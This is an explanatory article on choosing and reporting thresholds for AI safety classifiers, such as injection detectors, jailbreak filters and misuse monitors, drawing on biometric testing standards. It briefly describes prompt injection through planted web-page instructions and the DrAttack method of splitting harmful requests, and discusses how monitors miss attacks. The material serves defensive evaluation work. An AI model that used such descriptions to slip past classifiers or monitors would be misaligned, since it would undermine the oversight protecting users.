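# Setting and Reporting Thresholds for AI Safety Classifiers with Methods from Biometric Testing

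## Scores, thresholds and the two kinds of error

An AI safety classifier is a program that checks the text going into or coming out of a language model and gives it a single score, which is higher the more the text resembles an attack or a harmful request. Whoever runs the system picks a threshold. The system blocks text that scores above the threshold, or flags it for review, and lets the rest pass. It makes a mistake when a harmless text scores above the threshold or an attack scores below it. The threshold determines how often each mistake happens, so a claim about a classifier's quality is hard to interpret unless it states the threshold.

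Biometric systems, which recognise people by fingerprint, face, iris or voice, work in much the same way. A phone or border gate computes a score for how similar two samples are and accepts the person if the score reaches a threshold. Since the 1990s, biometric testers have argued over how to choose the threshold, how to report the resulting errors, and why errors differ between the laboratory and the field. They have recorded many of their answers in guides and international standards. Safety classifiers are much newer, and their testers have fewer established practices.

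### What the classifiers decide

An injection detector looks for instructions hidden in material that a language model processes on a user's behalf. The model receives its developer's instructions, the user's question and any retrieved web page or email as one run of text. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) explains that this makes it hard to keep instructions apart from data. An attacker can therefore plant a sentence in a web page that tells the model to send the user's files elsewhere. If the detector flags the page, the system can drop it or halt the task. If the detector wrongly flags an ordinary email, the assistant fails to use it, and the user may never learn why.

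A jailbreak filter checks the user's own words for jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to make the model produce something it was trained to refuse. A flag usually leads to an immediate refusal, so a false alarm usually denies an answer to someone with a legitimate question. According to *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025), which compares such filters, excessive false positives frustrate users, all the more because most real use is benign.

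A misuse monitor scans conversations for signs of abuse, such as writing malware or running a fraud, and flags suspicious ones for review by a human or a more capable model. The flag may have no immediate effect on the user. The reviewer may later close the account or find nothing wrong. A false alarm takes a few minutes of the reviewer's time and intrudes on the user's privacy, while a miss lets the abuse continue.

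### Moving the threshold

Suppose a jailbreak filter has scored ten harmless prompts and five attacks. The numbers are invented.

| Prompts | Scores |
|---|---|
| Harmless | 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.11, 0.15, 0.22, 0.31, 0.38, 0.56, 0.74 |
| Attacks | 0.27, 0.45, 0.62, 0.81, 0.93 |

The filter flags every prompt that scores above the threshold. Four possible thresholds give these results:

| Threshold | Harmless prompts flagged | False positive rate | Attacks flagged | Detection rate | Miss rate |
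|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 of 10 | 40% | 5 of 5 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.40 | 2 of 10 | 20% | 4 of 5 | 80% | 20% |
| 0.60 | 1 of 10 | 10% | 3 of 5 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.80 | 0 of 10 | 0% | 2 of 5 | 40% | 60% |

The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that the classifier flags. The detection rate is the share of attacks that it flags, and the miss rate is one minus the detection rate. An operating point is a threshold together with the false positive and miss rates it produces on a stated population. Each row of the table is an operating point. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases misses. With this classifier, no threshold brings both errors to zero, because one harmless prompt scores 0.74, higher than three of the attacks.

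An operator can learn almost nothing from a threshold without knowing the error rate it produces. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a comparison of malicious-prompt classifiers, treats 0.5 and 0.9 as "natural operating points", but the same score can mean different things on different classifiers. Nor does a score of 0.9 mean a 90% chance of attack. Akinrele and Gowda cite earlier work that found modern neural networks to be systematically overconfident. *Reflex-Guard* (2026), which describes a low-latency prompt filter, reports that one version of the filter flags 5.4% of harmless prompts, about 1 in 20, at the default threshold of 0.25. It recommends lowering the threshold to 0.03 where operators suspect DrAttack, a method that breaks a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces. Lowering the threshold can only increase the number of harmless prompts flagged, so operators need to know the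 size of the increase before they make the change.

The international standard for biometric testing, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), requires anyone who reports the rate at which a system wrongly rejects people to also report the rate at which it wrongly accepts them at the same threshold.

### ROC curves, DET curves and AUROC

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the detection rate on the vertical axis for every possible threshold. A perfect classifier would reach the top left corner. Good classifiers bunch together near that corner, which makes the plot hard to use. On a linear scale, false positive rates of 0.1% and 1% nearly overlap, although the second produces ten times as many false alarms.

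In 1997 Martin, Doddington and colleagues, in *The DET Curve in Assessment of Detection Task Performance*, proposed a remedy for speech recognition tests. The detection error tradeoff (DET) curve plots the two error rates against each other, misses against false alarms, on scales that stretch out the small values. Martin and colleagues used the normal deviate scale, which replaces each rate with the matching number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Let harmless scores follow a bell curve with mean u₀ and attack scores one with mean u₁, both with a standard deviation of 1, and write Φ for the cumulative normal distribution. At threshold c,

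false positive rate = Φ(u₀ − c) and miss rate = Φ(c − u₁).

Applying the inverse of Φ puts u₀ − c on one axis and c − u₁ on the other. These add up to u₀ − u₁ at every threshold, so the curve is a straight line that slopes down at 45 degrees. The wider the gap between the two means, the closer the line lies to the lower left corner. Real score distributions are only roughly bell-shaped, but the speech systems Martin and colleagues tested gave approximately straight lines over much of their range. Many biometric reports use logarithmic axes instead, which ISO/IEC also permits.

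Martin and colleagues also marked two points on each curve. One was the point that minimised a weighted total of misses and false alarms. In one evaluation, each miss counted ten times as much as a false alarm. The other was the point where the developers had set the threshold for their yes-or-no decisions. The distance between the two points showed how well the developers had chosen their threshold, but not how well the system ranked the speakers.

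AUROC, the area under the ROC curve, summarizes the curve in one number. Hanley and McNeil gave its standard interpretation for medical imaging in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*. It is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased patient looks more suspicious to the rater than a randomly chosen healthy one. For a safety classifier, it is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. The 10 harmless prompts and 5 attacks for the invented filter above form 50 pairs. The attack at 0.27 outscores six harmless prompts, the next two outscore eight and nine, respectively, and the top two outscore all ten. The attack therefore scores higher in 43 of the 50 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.86.

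A rival filter gives one harmless prompt the highest score of all. Three of the five attacks outscore the other nine harmless prompts, and the remaining two outscore eight of them. That makes 9 + 9 + 9 + 8 + 8 = 43 correctly ordered pairs out of 50, so the rival's AUROC is also 0.86. But if the operator tolerates no false alarms, the original filter catches two of the five attacks and the rival catches none. If the operator tolerates two false alarms in ten, the rival catches all five and the original catches four. The AUROCs don't reflect these differences because they average over all thresholds, including ones nobody would use. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) make this objection to the way researchers evaluate jailbreak detectors. They argue in *Beyond AUROC* that a detector can have a high AUROC and still miss most of one kind of attack at a strict false positive rate. They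 would keep AUROC as a secondary measure of ranking, but ISO/IEC deprecates it along with other single-number summaries. A tester who wants an overall figure has to derive it from something operational, such as the harm each kind of error causes, and explain the derivation.

### Verification and watchlist search

Biometric systems do two jobs. One is verification, in which a person claims an identity and the system compares one new sample with the one stored record for that identity, as when someone unlocks a phone. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts as the same person. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons of a person with their own record that it wrongly rejects.

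Both rates count single comparisons. A person at a gate may get three tries, and sometimes the sensor captures nothing usable, so testers keep separate figures for whole transactions. With one try allowed, ISO/IEC gives

false reject rate = failure-to-acquire rate + false non-match rate × (1 − failure-to-acquire rate).

If the sensor fails on 2% of fingers and the comparison wrongly rejects 1% of the remainder, the door stays shut for 2.98% of authorized users. Safety classifiers can also fail to score an input. Two of the guardrails compared in *When Benchmarks Lie* could not evaluate attacks on tool-using agents because they did not support the format. The system still has to handle inputs that its classifier cannot score, and if it passes them by default, it misses every attack in that format.

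In identification, the person need not claim anything. Drozdowski, Rathgeb and colleagues (2020), in *Demographic Bias in Biometrics*, describe it as a one-to-many search of a database, as against the one-to-one comparison of verification. A police camera that checks passing faces against a watchlist does this, and most of the people it sees are not on the list. A stranger now has as many chances of a false match as the list has entries. If the comparisons err independently, a list of N people gives

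false-positive identification rate = 1 − (1 − false match rate)ᴺ.

A false match rate of 1 in 10,000 is low for a single comparison, but a system with that rate would wrongly flag about 9.5% of passers-by who are not on a watchlist of 1,000 people, and about 63% if the watchlist had 10,000. The formula behind these figures assumes that comparisons are independent. ISO/IEC warns that comparisons involving the same person are correlated and that some search methods do not follow the formula, though it gives an example of one face recognition system, tested on up to 691,282 enrolled people, for which the formula held approximately.

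A misuse monitor resembles the watchlist camera more than the phone. Users make no claim for it to check, most of them are innocent, and a match with any one of many categories is enough for a flag. Twenty misuse categories, each with a false positive rate of 0.1%, would together flag nearly 2% of harmless conversations if their errors were independent. Under the same assumption, a user who sends 1,000 harmless messages has a 63% chance of at least one flag at a false positive rate of 0.1% per message. In practice, false alarms probably cluster. A nurse who often asks about overdoses might set off a monitor every week, while most other users never would. ISO/IEC notes that false positives in biometric searches also sometimes concentrate in certain transactions. Testers therefore have to say whether a rate applies per message, per conversation or per user.

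### The same words for opposite errors

A "false positive" is a security breach in biometric verification but an inconvenience in safety classification. In verification, a positive is a match, which leads the system to accept the person. Mansfield and Wayman (2002), in *Best Practices in Testing and Reporting Performance of Biometric Devices*, a guide from Britain's National Physical Laboratory, therefore describe false positives as impostor attempts that the system accepts. For a safety classifier, a positive is an alarm, so a false positive is an innocent user whom the system stops.

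| | Verification | Watchlist search | Safety classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| A high score suggests | the rightful user | a listed person | an attack |
| Security failure | false match rate | false-negative identification rate | miss rate |
| Inconvenience to the innocent | false non-match rate | false-positive identification rate | false positive rate |

Watchlist search uses these terms as AI does, since a positive is an alarm in both. Mansfield and Wayman found that the literature on access control used "false acceptance" for a sample wrongly matched to another person's record, while the literature on large identification systems often called the same event a "false rejection". Both terms made sense in their settings. Someone applying for a benefit open only to new claimants is claiming not to be in the records, and a false match causes that claim to be rejected. A fingerprint reader's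 false match rate should be compared with a safety classifier's miss rate, because both measure failures to stop what should be stopped. Comparing their "false positive rates" would be misleading, because a false positive from the classifier flags harmless content, while one from the fingerprint reader can let in an impostor.

### Which error testers fix

Makers of verification systems usually choose an acceptable rate of false matches, which are the security errors, set the threshold to achieve it, and report the resulting false non-match rate. An example in ISO/IEC's standard sets the threshold of a face recognition system at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000. AI safety researchers tend instead to choose a rate of false positives, which are the errors that cause inconvenience, and report how many attacks the classifier detects at that rate.

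Tehabsim and colleagues write the AI procedure out. Take a calibration set C of harmless prompts and a budget α for false positives. The threshold τ is the (1 − α) quantile of the scores in C:

τ = Q₁₋α({s(x) : x in C}).

With a budget of 1%, about ten of 1,000 harmless prompts score above the threshold. This step does not use the attacks. Tehabsim and colleagues use a budget of 5% to compare their results with earlier work and a stricter 1% for deployment.

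Both habits come from what testers can sample. A biometric tester can produce a very large number of comparisons between strangers by comparing everyone in the test group with everyone else. A group of n people yields n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 1,000 volunteers give 499,500, and a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 should produce about 50 false matches. The pairs are not independent, because they share people, and rules for test size have to allow for that, but they do come from the population of interest. A safety tester can likewise collect harmless prompts in bulk, but cannot sample future attacks. An attacker who learns that a filter catches one wording will try another, so a detection rate of 90% describes only the attacks in the test collection.

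Testers in both fields therefore set a fixed rate for the error that comes from people who are not trying to beat the system. Mansfield and Wayman define the impostor in an ordinary test as making a "zero-effort" attempt, in which a stranger presents their own finger as if it were the right one. The ISO/IEC standard excludes deliberate subversion from its scope. A false match rate of 1 in 10,000 doesn't measure how often a system would accept a silicone copy of the owner's finger, which requires a separate test. But it does bound the risk from one real route to a break-in. In AI safety, the fixed rate bounds only how often the classifier flags harmless use, and security depends on a detection rate that varies with the attacks chosen for the test.

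The AI habit also has a commercial reason. Benign prompts make up most real traffic, and, as Akinrele and Gowda observe, even a modest false positive rate can make a safeguard unusable. Some researchers start from the security side instead. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026), for example, defines the missed-attack rate as the risk and the share of benign inputs that pass as the utility. Its formal set-up assumes that the labelled examples are independent draws from one unknown distribution. That is a workable approximation for harmless traffic, but it fails when an attacker deliberately uses a new method.

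### Base rates and precision

Even a well-chosen operating point leaves open what a flag is worth. That depends on the base rate, the share of real traffic that consists of attacks. Write b for the base rate, D for the detection rate and F for the false positive rate. Out of all traffic, a share bD consists of attacks that the classifier flags, and a share (1 − b)F consists of harmless inputs that it flags. Precision, the share of flagged inputs that truly are attacks, is then

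precision = bD / (bD + (1 − b)F).

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 prompts a day, of which 100 are attacks. A classifier with 90% detection and a 1% false positive rate flags 90 attacks. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless prompts, which is 9,999. Precision is 90 out of 10,089, or 0.9%, so a reviewer would open about 112 flagged prompts for every real attack. Raising detection to 100% would increase precision only to 1%. For this service, precision depends almost entirely on the false positive rate. Lowering that rate to 0.1%, with detection still at 90%, would raise precision to about 8%.

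| False positive rate | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 47% |
| 0.001% | about 10 | 90% |

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson applied the formula to software that searches computer logs for break-ins. The example was a small installation with 1,000,000 log records a day and two intrusions, each touching ten records, which gives a base rate of 2 in 100,000. Even with perfect detection, the false positive rate had to fall to about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of alarms to be real. Axelsson expected that a security officer faced with mostly false alarms would soon ignore them all, based on evidence from control rooms in power stations and paper mills, since nobody had yet run the experiment in computer security.

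Precision figures from a test collection can be badly misleading, because the collection usually contains a far higher proportion of attacks than real traffic does. *Reflex-Guard* reports precision above 0.93 for its best models. But at the 5.4% false positive rate reported in the same paper, with one attack in 10,000 prompts, precision cannot exceed 0.2%, even if the filter catches every attack. The precision of injection detectors on realistic traffic has to be measured, because a figure obtained at one base rate does not apply at another.

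How much low precision matters depends on what happens after a flag. For a misuse monitor, precision affects the reviewers' workload and whether they keep taking the alarms seriously. A filter that blocks automatically has no reviewers, so the operator may accept low precision if the false positive rate is low enough that few users are ever wrongly refused.

### Three kinds of test

Error rates also depend on where the tester measured them. Mansfield and Wayman adopted a division of evaluations into technology, scenario and operational types, which ISO/IEC's standard keeps. In a technology evaluation, testers run algorithms on a fixed collection of samples that the developers have not seen. Anyone with the collection can repeat the test exactly. Mansfield and Wayman add that the collection should be neither too easy nor too hard, or the test will not distinguish between the algorithms. Running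 a jailbreak filter on a benchmark is a technology evaluation, and its results are specific to that benchmark. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, a language model prompted to judge whether inputs were malicious flagged 18.9% of harmless inputs overall but 91.1% of one set of ordinary emails, under one wording of its instructions.

A scenario evaluation tests a complete system in a realistic setting with recruited people, such as volunteers walking through a mock border gate. The tester knows who everyone is and can control the conditions, but no two runs are exactly alike. The nearest AI equivalent is a trial in which hired testers try the whole product, some using it normally and others attacking it. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2007), the part of the standard that covers these two methods, classifies the large majority of biometric tests as one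 or the other.

An operational evaluation measures the installed system on its actual users. It comes closest to measuring what an operator cares about, but it is the hardest to do well because conditions vary, nobody can repeat the test exactly, and the tester often does not know the correct answer for each case. Such tests are needed because performance in the field can differ greatly from performance in the laboratory. Wayman, Possolo and Mansfield recall in *Fundamental Issues in Biometric Performance Testing* that the Biometric Consortium was already asking in 1994 why the two differed, often by orders of magnitude.

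Live traffic has no labels showing which inputs are attacks, which makes a safety classifier's miss rate harder to estimate than its false positive rate. To estimate the false positive rate, reviewers can read a sample of the flagged inputs, use it to estimate how many of all the flagged inputs are harmless, and divide that number by total traffic. This gives a fair estimate because nearly all traffic is harmless. Misses are harder to count because they are scattered among the inputs that passed. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack and the classifier detects 90% of attacks, a reviewer would have to read about 100,000 passed prompts to expect to find one miss.

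## Fingerprint and face unlock certification

Companies that make fingerprint sensors or face unlock systems for phones or security keys can ask an independent laboratory to certify them. The laboratory measures how often the product accepts a stranger, rejects its owner, or accepts a fake finger or face. One such programme follows *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), published by the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that writes standards for logging in without passwords. Google has its own limits for Android phones, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets rules for biometric logins to federal services.

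### The limits

These programmes mostly set their limits for whole transactions, retries included. The false accept rate is the share of strangers' transactions that end in acceptance, and the false reject rate is the share of the owner's transactions that end in rejection. A species of fake is a group of fakes made by one method, such as gelatin casts from a single recipe. The current version of the FIDO requirements, 4.1, has four levels:

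| | BioLevel 1 | BioLevel 1+ | BioLevel 2 | BioLevel 2+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in the accept and reject tests | 25 | 245 | 25 | 245 |
| Highest false accept rate | 1% | 0.01% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Highest false reject rate | 7% | 5% | 7% | 5% |
| Highest acceptance rate for any tested species of fake | 15% | 15% | 7% | 7% |

The number in a level's name determines the limit on fakes, and a plus sign means the test is larger. One paragraph of the requirements assigns the false accept limits to the levels differently from the table, but the test sizes and the alliance's sample calculations agree with the table.

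At the two levels without a plus sign, the company must also submit its own test results, from at least 245 people, to support its claim of a false accept rate of 1 in 10,000 or better. The laboratory then checks that the results of its own smaller test are consistent with the claim. A test with 25 people making ten transactions each gives about 6,000 comparisons between strangers, so a single false accept would mean a rate of 1 in 6,000, which is too high.

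This division of labour is fairly new. FIDO Alliance's 2021 version required every product to undergo a laboratory test on 245 people and have a false accept rate below 1 in 10,000. FIDO Alliance's *Resource Documentation* now lists that version as retired. A buyer who wants independent evidence for the 1 in 10,000 figure now has to look for the plus sign.

Android's *Measure biometric unlock security* sorts products into three classes. All three have the same limits for ordinary errors, a false accept rate of 1 in 50,000 and a false reject rate of 10%. The classes differ in how many fakes they tolerate:

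| Highest acceptance rate for fakes | Class 3 | Class 2 | Class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All species together | 7% | 20% | 30% |
| Level A species (easy to make) | 7% | 20% | 30% |
| Level B species (harder to make) | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Any single species | 40% | 40% | 40% |

A Class 3 phone can go 72 hours before it asks for the PIN or password again, and other apps, such as a bank's, can rely on its biometric check. A Class 2 phone must ask for the PIN or password every 24 hours, and also after four idle hours or three failed attempts. A Class 1 phone cannot offer its biometric check to other apps. Phones in Classes 2 and 3 must also protect their biometric data from software that would read or replace it. A Class 3 phone may accept one kind of fake up to 40% of the time if it does well enough against the rest, although Android strongly recommends a limit of 7% for each kind.

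NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) require a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 or better for every demographic group at one fixed threshold. They recommend, but do not require, a false non-match rate below 5% and a fake acceptance rate below 7%. The false match limit used to be 1 in 1,000. Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance* attributes the change to better technology and a wish to align with other standards, including FIDO's. Users who authenticate with a biometric must still have a physical device as well, partly because the false match rate does not account for deliberate impersonation.

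### No errors in N trials

In the FIDO test, each person enrolls and then makes ten transactions as the rightful owner. The laboratory varies the conditions, such as the lighting for a face or the moisture of a finger. It stores the samples and later compares them with everyone else's records to measure false accepts. A good product may make no false accepts in the whole test, but its true rate is still not zero. The rule of 3 gives an upper bound for that rate.

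Suppose the true rate is p and the N comparisons are independent. The chance of seeing no errors is (1 − p)ᴺ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, since any higher rate would have produced at least one error more than 95% of the time. Taking logarithms, and using the fact that ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, gives

(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/N ≈ 3/N.

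A laboratory therefore needs about 30,000 comparisons without an error to show an error rate below 1 in 10,000. The test uses 245 people because a group of that size forms 29,890 pairs. The rule works for any error-free series of independent trials, including tests of software agents.

The FIDO Alliance uses a lower confidence level, 80%, for its pass mark. The same derivation with 0.20 in place of 0.05 gives a bound of 1.61/N. With 29,890 pairs, the bound is 0.0054%, or about 1 in 18,600. At 80% confidence, 180 people would have been enough.

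The small test can show much less. In January 2025 the Taiwanese company Elan received a Level 2 certificate for a fingerprint sensor. Biometric Update's *Elan gets Level 2 FIDO Biometric Component Certification from Fime* gives the sensor's false accept rate as 0%, against a limit of 1%. If the laboratory tested the minimum of 25 people, it had 300 pairs, and the upper bound on the true rate is 0.54% at 80% confidence or 1% at 95%. The sensor clearly passed, but its true rate could still be 50 times 1 in 10,000.

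If errors do occur, the laboratory estimates the upper bound by bootstrapping. It draws 245 people at random from the original 245, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. For each person drawn, it also resamples their transactions and the strangers' records used for comparison. It then calculates the false accept rate and repeats the process at least 1,000 times. The product passes if 80% of the resulting rates fall below the limit. A test without errors still requires the rule of 3, because every resample would also have no errors and the bootstrapped bound would be zero.

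In a simulation with 298,900 comparisons, the FIDO Alliance found that a product could make 23 false accepts, a rate of 1 in 13,000, and still meet the limit at 80% confidence. At 95% confidence, it could make only 17. The lower confidence level favours the manufacturer, since a product whose true rate is exactly at the limit has up to a 20% chance of passing. The alliance reasons that companies aim well below the limit to avoid failing by bad luck. That is plausible, but it depends on companies being cautious, which the test does not measure.

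### Thirty errors for an estimate

A bound on the error rate is enough for a pass or fail decision, but estimating the rate itself, for example to compare two products, requires observing some errors. *Contamination at the Operating Point* (Dai, Taha et al., 2026) uses two rules of thumb for how many. The rule of 30, from the speech researcher George Doddington, requires at least 30 errors. A looser rule, common in computer vision, requires ten.

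The reason for 30 is that a count of rare, independent errors has a standard deviation of about the square root of the count. For 30 errures this is 5.5, or 18% of the count. A 90% confidence interval extends 1.645 standard deviations either way, or 30% of the count. If a tester counts 30 errors in 300,000 comparisons, the true rate is probably between 0.7 and 1.3 in 10,000. With ten errors, the 95% interval extends 62% either way. *On the Reliability of Biometric Datasets* (2025) gives rules for higher precision, such as about 370 errors to know a rate within 10% at 95% confidence.

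For a rate of 1 in 10,000, these rules lead to very different test sizes:

| Aim | Comparisons | People, if each pair counts once |
|---|---|---|
| No errors, 80% bound | 16,100 | 180 |
| No errors, 95% bound | about 30,000 | 245 |
| 10 errors expected | 100,000 | 448 |
| 30 errors expected | 300,000 | 776 |
| Within 10%, at 95% confidence | 3,700,000 | 2,721 |

A test with 245 people can therefore show that a product is probably below the limit, but it cannot rank two products that both pass. The same arithmetic applies to safety classifiers, so one with a false positive rate of 0.1% has to process about 30,000 harmless prompts before a tester can expect 30 false positives.

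### Repeated trials by the same people

All these calculations assume independent trials, and people do not provide them. Someone with very dry skin may fail all ten transactions, while the next person passes all ten. If every person either always passed or always failed, 25 people making ten transactions each would tell the tester no more than 25 single transactions. In general, n people making m trials each are worth about

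nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent trials, where ρ is the correlation between two trials by the same person. With 25 people, ten trials and a correlation of 0.5, 250 transactions are worth about 45.

For a test with no false rejects, the FIDO Alliance cautiously counts one trial per person. With 25 people, the 80% bound is 1.61/25, or 6.4%, just below the 7% limit. Resampling whole people in the bootstrap has a similar purpose, since it keeps each person's failures together. But *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks* (2023) finds that bootstrap intervals contain the true false reject rate less often than they should when that rate is close to zero. For false accepts, intervals that ignore the dependence become less reliable as the error rate rises.

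Comparisons between strangers are also dependent, because the same person can appear in several of them. Someone with an average-looking face, for example, may match several strangers. For a long time, convention determined how much allowance to make for this. Under the most pessimistic rule, from Mansfield and Wayman, the sample size is in effect the number of people rather than the number of pairs, so showing a rate of 1 in 10,000 would require about 30,000 people.

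Dai and colleagues measured the dependence between comparisons in IJB-C, a public collection of face images of 3,531 people. They resampled the people 1,000 times to see how much the false match rate varied, and calculated how many independent comparisons would vary by the same amount. The collection's 15.6 million comparisons between strangers were equivalent to about 1.2 million independent ones at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, and about 2.7 million at 1 in 1,000,000. At the stricter rate, fewer than three false matches would be expected from that many independent comparisons, so the collection cannot support the results researchers often report for it. At 1 in 10,000, it easily satisfies the rule of 30.

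The loss is smaller in a small group, where each person takes part in fewer comparisons. If c is the covariance between two comparisons that share a person, n people give approximately

n(n − 1)/2 ÷ (1 + 2(n − 2)c/p)

independent comparisons. Dai and colleagues found c to be 4.6 × 10⁻⁸ at a false match rate p of 1 in 10,000. With that value, the 29,890 pairs in the FIDO test are worth about 24,400, and the 80% bound for a test without errors rises only from 0.0054% to 0.0066%. The covariance comes from one face recognition model and could be quite different for a fingerprint sensor, but it suggests that counting pairs is a reasonable approximation for a group of 245 people and a poor one for several thousand.

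### Retries

Each retry adds to the chance of a false match, as each extra comparison does with a longer watchlist. If a stranger has a 1% chance of unlocking a device on each try, independently of the other tries, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is 63%. This is why the FIDO Alliance sets its error limits for whole transactions, which can include several attempts. The company decides how many attempts a transaction allows, and the laboratory tests the product with that number. Allowing more attempts helps an owner with a wet finger but also gives a stranger more chances, so the operating point includes the retry policy as well as the threshold.

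Enrolling several fingers has the same effect. A phone that accepts either of two fingers has about twice the false accept rate of a phone that accepts one. The alliance uses the watchlist formula, with the number of fingers in place of the number of entries, and caps the result at 1 in 10,000. A company that has shown a rate of 1 in 50,000 for one finger can therefore let users enroll five.

A certified phone may allow several transactions before it requires a PIN, so the device needs its own limit. NIST allows five consecutive failures, or ten if the system can detect fakes. After that, the user must wait at least 30 seconds before each try. After 50 failures, or 100 with fake detection, the device must turn off the biometric. At a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, there is about a 1% chance that at least one of 100 independent tries by strangers succeeds.

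The cap gives less protection against fakes. If each try with a fake has a 7% chance of acceptance and the tries are independent, five tries give a 30% chance of success, and 100 tries make success almost certain. But tries with the same fake are hardly independent. If 7% of fakes always work and the rest never do, an attacker with one fake still has a 7% chance after 100 tries. The average acceptance rate is 7% in both cases, so a tester needs the results for each fake to tell them apart.

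### When the sensor captures nothing

Testers must also decide how to count a failure to acquire, where the sensor gets no usable sample because, for example, the finger is wet or the room is dark. When the owner tries to unlock the phone, the FIDO Alliance counts the transaction as a false reject if every attempt fails this way, since the phone stays locked. It leaves these failures out of the false accept rate, which the laboratory calculates from stored samples. In tests with fakes, it includes the transaction in the total but does not count it as an error, because a product may respond to a suspected fake by refusing to capture it.

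Android instead excludes from the total any tries in which the sensor didn't capture enough data. The difference can decide whether a product passes. Suppose a tester presents a fake 150 times, the phone unlocks 10 times, and the sensor captures nothing in 50 cases. By the FIDO method, the acceptance rate is 10 out of 150, or 6.7%, which is below the 7% limit. By the Android method, it is 10 out of 100, or 10%. Neither method is wrong, but a reader has to know which one the tester used.

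People can also fail to enroll, which means the product cannot create a record for them after three tries. The FIDO laboratory notes each failure and recruits another person. The false reject rate then leaves out the people for whom the product works worst, so the laboratory has to report enrollment failures separately.

### Testing with fakes

ISO/IEC 30107-3 is the international standard for tests with fakes. *Biometric Presentation Attack Detection* (Tolosana, Gomez-Barrero and colleagues, 2019) gives its main definitions. The attack error rate is the share of one species (type) of fake that the detector classifies as real, so a test with 14 species produces 14 attack error rates. The other error rate is the share of real fingers or faces that the detector classifies as fake.

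Separate rates for each species matter because slightly different fakes can succeed at very different rates. Tolosana and colleagues describe an earlier test of a fingerprint method that missed 5.7% of fakes across 12 species. All of the misses came from a single fake made of orange Play-Doh. An attacker who knows this can choose that fake, so the average understates the risk.

For the same reason, the standard rejects averaging the error rates on fakes and real samples. A detector that misses 19% of fakes and rejects 1% of real users has the same average as one with 10% of each, although the two would suit different purposes. Testers can instead report the share of each species of fake that gets through when the detector rejects 1% of real users. The 2023 revision nevertheless added a combined figure. According to Biometric Update's *ID R&D breaks down new biometric spoof evaluation metric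 RIAPAR*, it includes both the fakes a system accepts and the real samples it rejects. If it left out the rejected real samples, a system could get a perfect score by rejecting everyone.

In a FIDO test, the laboratory chooses six Level A species, such as a printed photo, and eight Level B species, such as a gelatin finger or a paper mask. It tailors four of the Level B species to the technology in the product. It then makes one fake of each species for each of 15 people, 210 in all. It checks the quality of the fakes, for example by confirming that they fool a similar system without fake detection. A tester presents each fake in ten transactions. Of the 150 transactions for each species, the product may accept at most 10 under the 7% limit and 22 under the 15% limit.

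The laboratory compares the measured rate directly with the limit, without applying the 80% upper bound. If the 150 transactions were independent, 10 acceptances would be compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 12%. The uncertainty is greater because the transactions come from only 15 fakes. Even a species that never succeeds in the test could have a true rate of up to 2% if the transactions are independent, or about 18% if each fake either always works or never does.

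The threshold has to stay the same in every part of the test. The company sets it beforehand, on its own development data, to match the false accept rate it claims. The laboratory uses that threshold for strangers, owners and fakes. Otherwise a company could use a strict threshold against fakes and a lenient one for device owners, and report two good results that the product doesn't achieve at any single threshold.

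The people in the test also have to be new to the system. Dai and colleagues showed how much this can matter by testing a face recognition model on a collection of 93,431 people, most of whom also appeared in the model's training data. At a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, the model wrongly rejected 0.46% of genuine comparisons. After they removed the people who were in the training data and set the threshold again, it wrongly rejected 1.65%. At a false match rate of 1 in 1,000,000, the increase was from 1.38% to 19.14%. The model had learned to separate the faces it was trained on, so few of them scored as similar to each other, and the threshold came out too low for new people. A FIDO laboratory largely avoids this problem by recruiting its own test subjects.

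### Searching for the strongest fake

Testing with a weak fake can make a product look more secure than it is, so Android divides its test into two phases. In the calibration phase, the tester looks for the way of presenting each species (type of fake) that fools the phone most reliably. The tester then measures the acceptance rate in the test phase. For safety classifiers, calibration usually means setting the threshold, but here the threshold stays fixed and the tester adjusts the attack.

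To test face unlock, the tester starts with a high-quality photo or video of the enrolled person. The tester can cut a paper print along the outline of the face, bend it at the cheeks to suggest depth, and add eye holes to blink through. The tester holds it 20 to 80 cm from the phone, moves it up and down in steps of 10 degrees, then left and right, and records every position that unlocks the phone. Changing the light or smudging the lens may also help. Android asks testers to repeat the search with people of different ages, genders and ethnicities, because a phone may be easier to fool with some faces than with others.

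The tester then enrolls at least ten people and makes at least ten attempts for each, using the best position found. The acceptance rate is the number of successful unlocks divided by the number of attempts. Android recommends 385 attempts per person, which takes about 32 hours for ten people. The larger number is meant to give a margin of error of 5 percentage points, so a measured rate of 7% would mean a true rate between 2% and 12%, a range that includes both Class 3 and Class 2 phones.

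The search makes the result more relevant to security, because a real attacker would also experiment before an attempt. But it covers only variations on known species. For example, the tester looks for the best angle for a photo but does not try to invent a different kind of attack.

### Fakes outside the test

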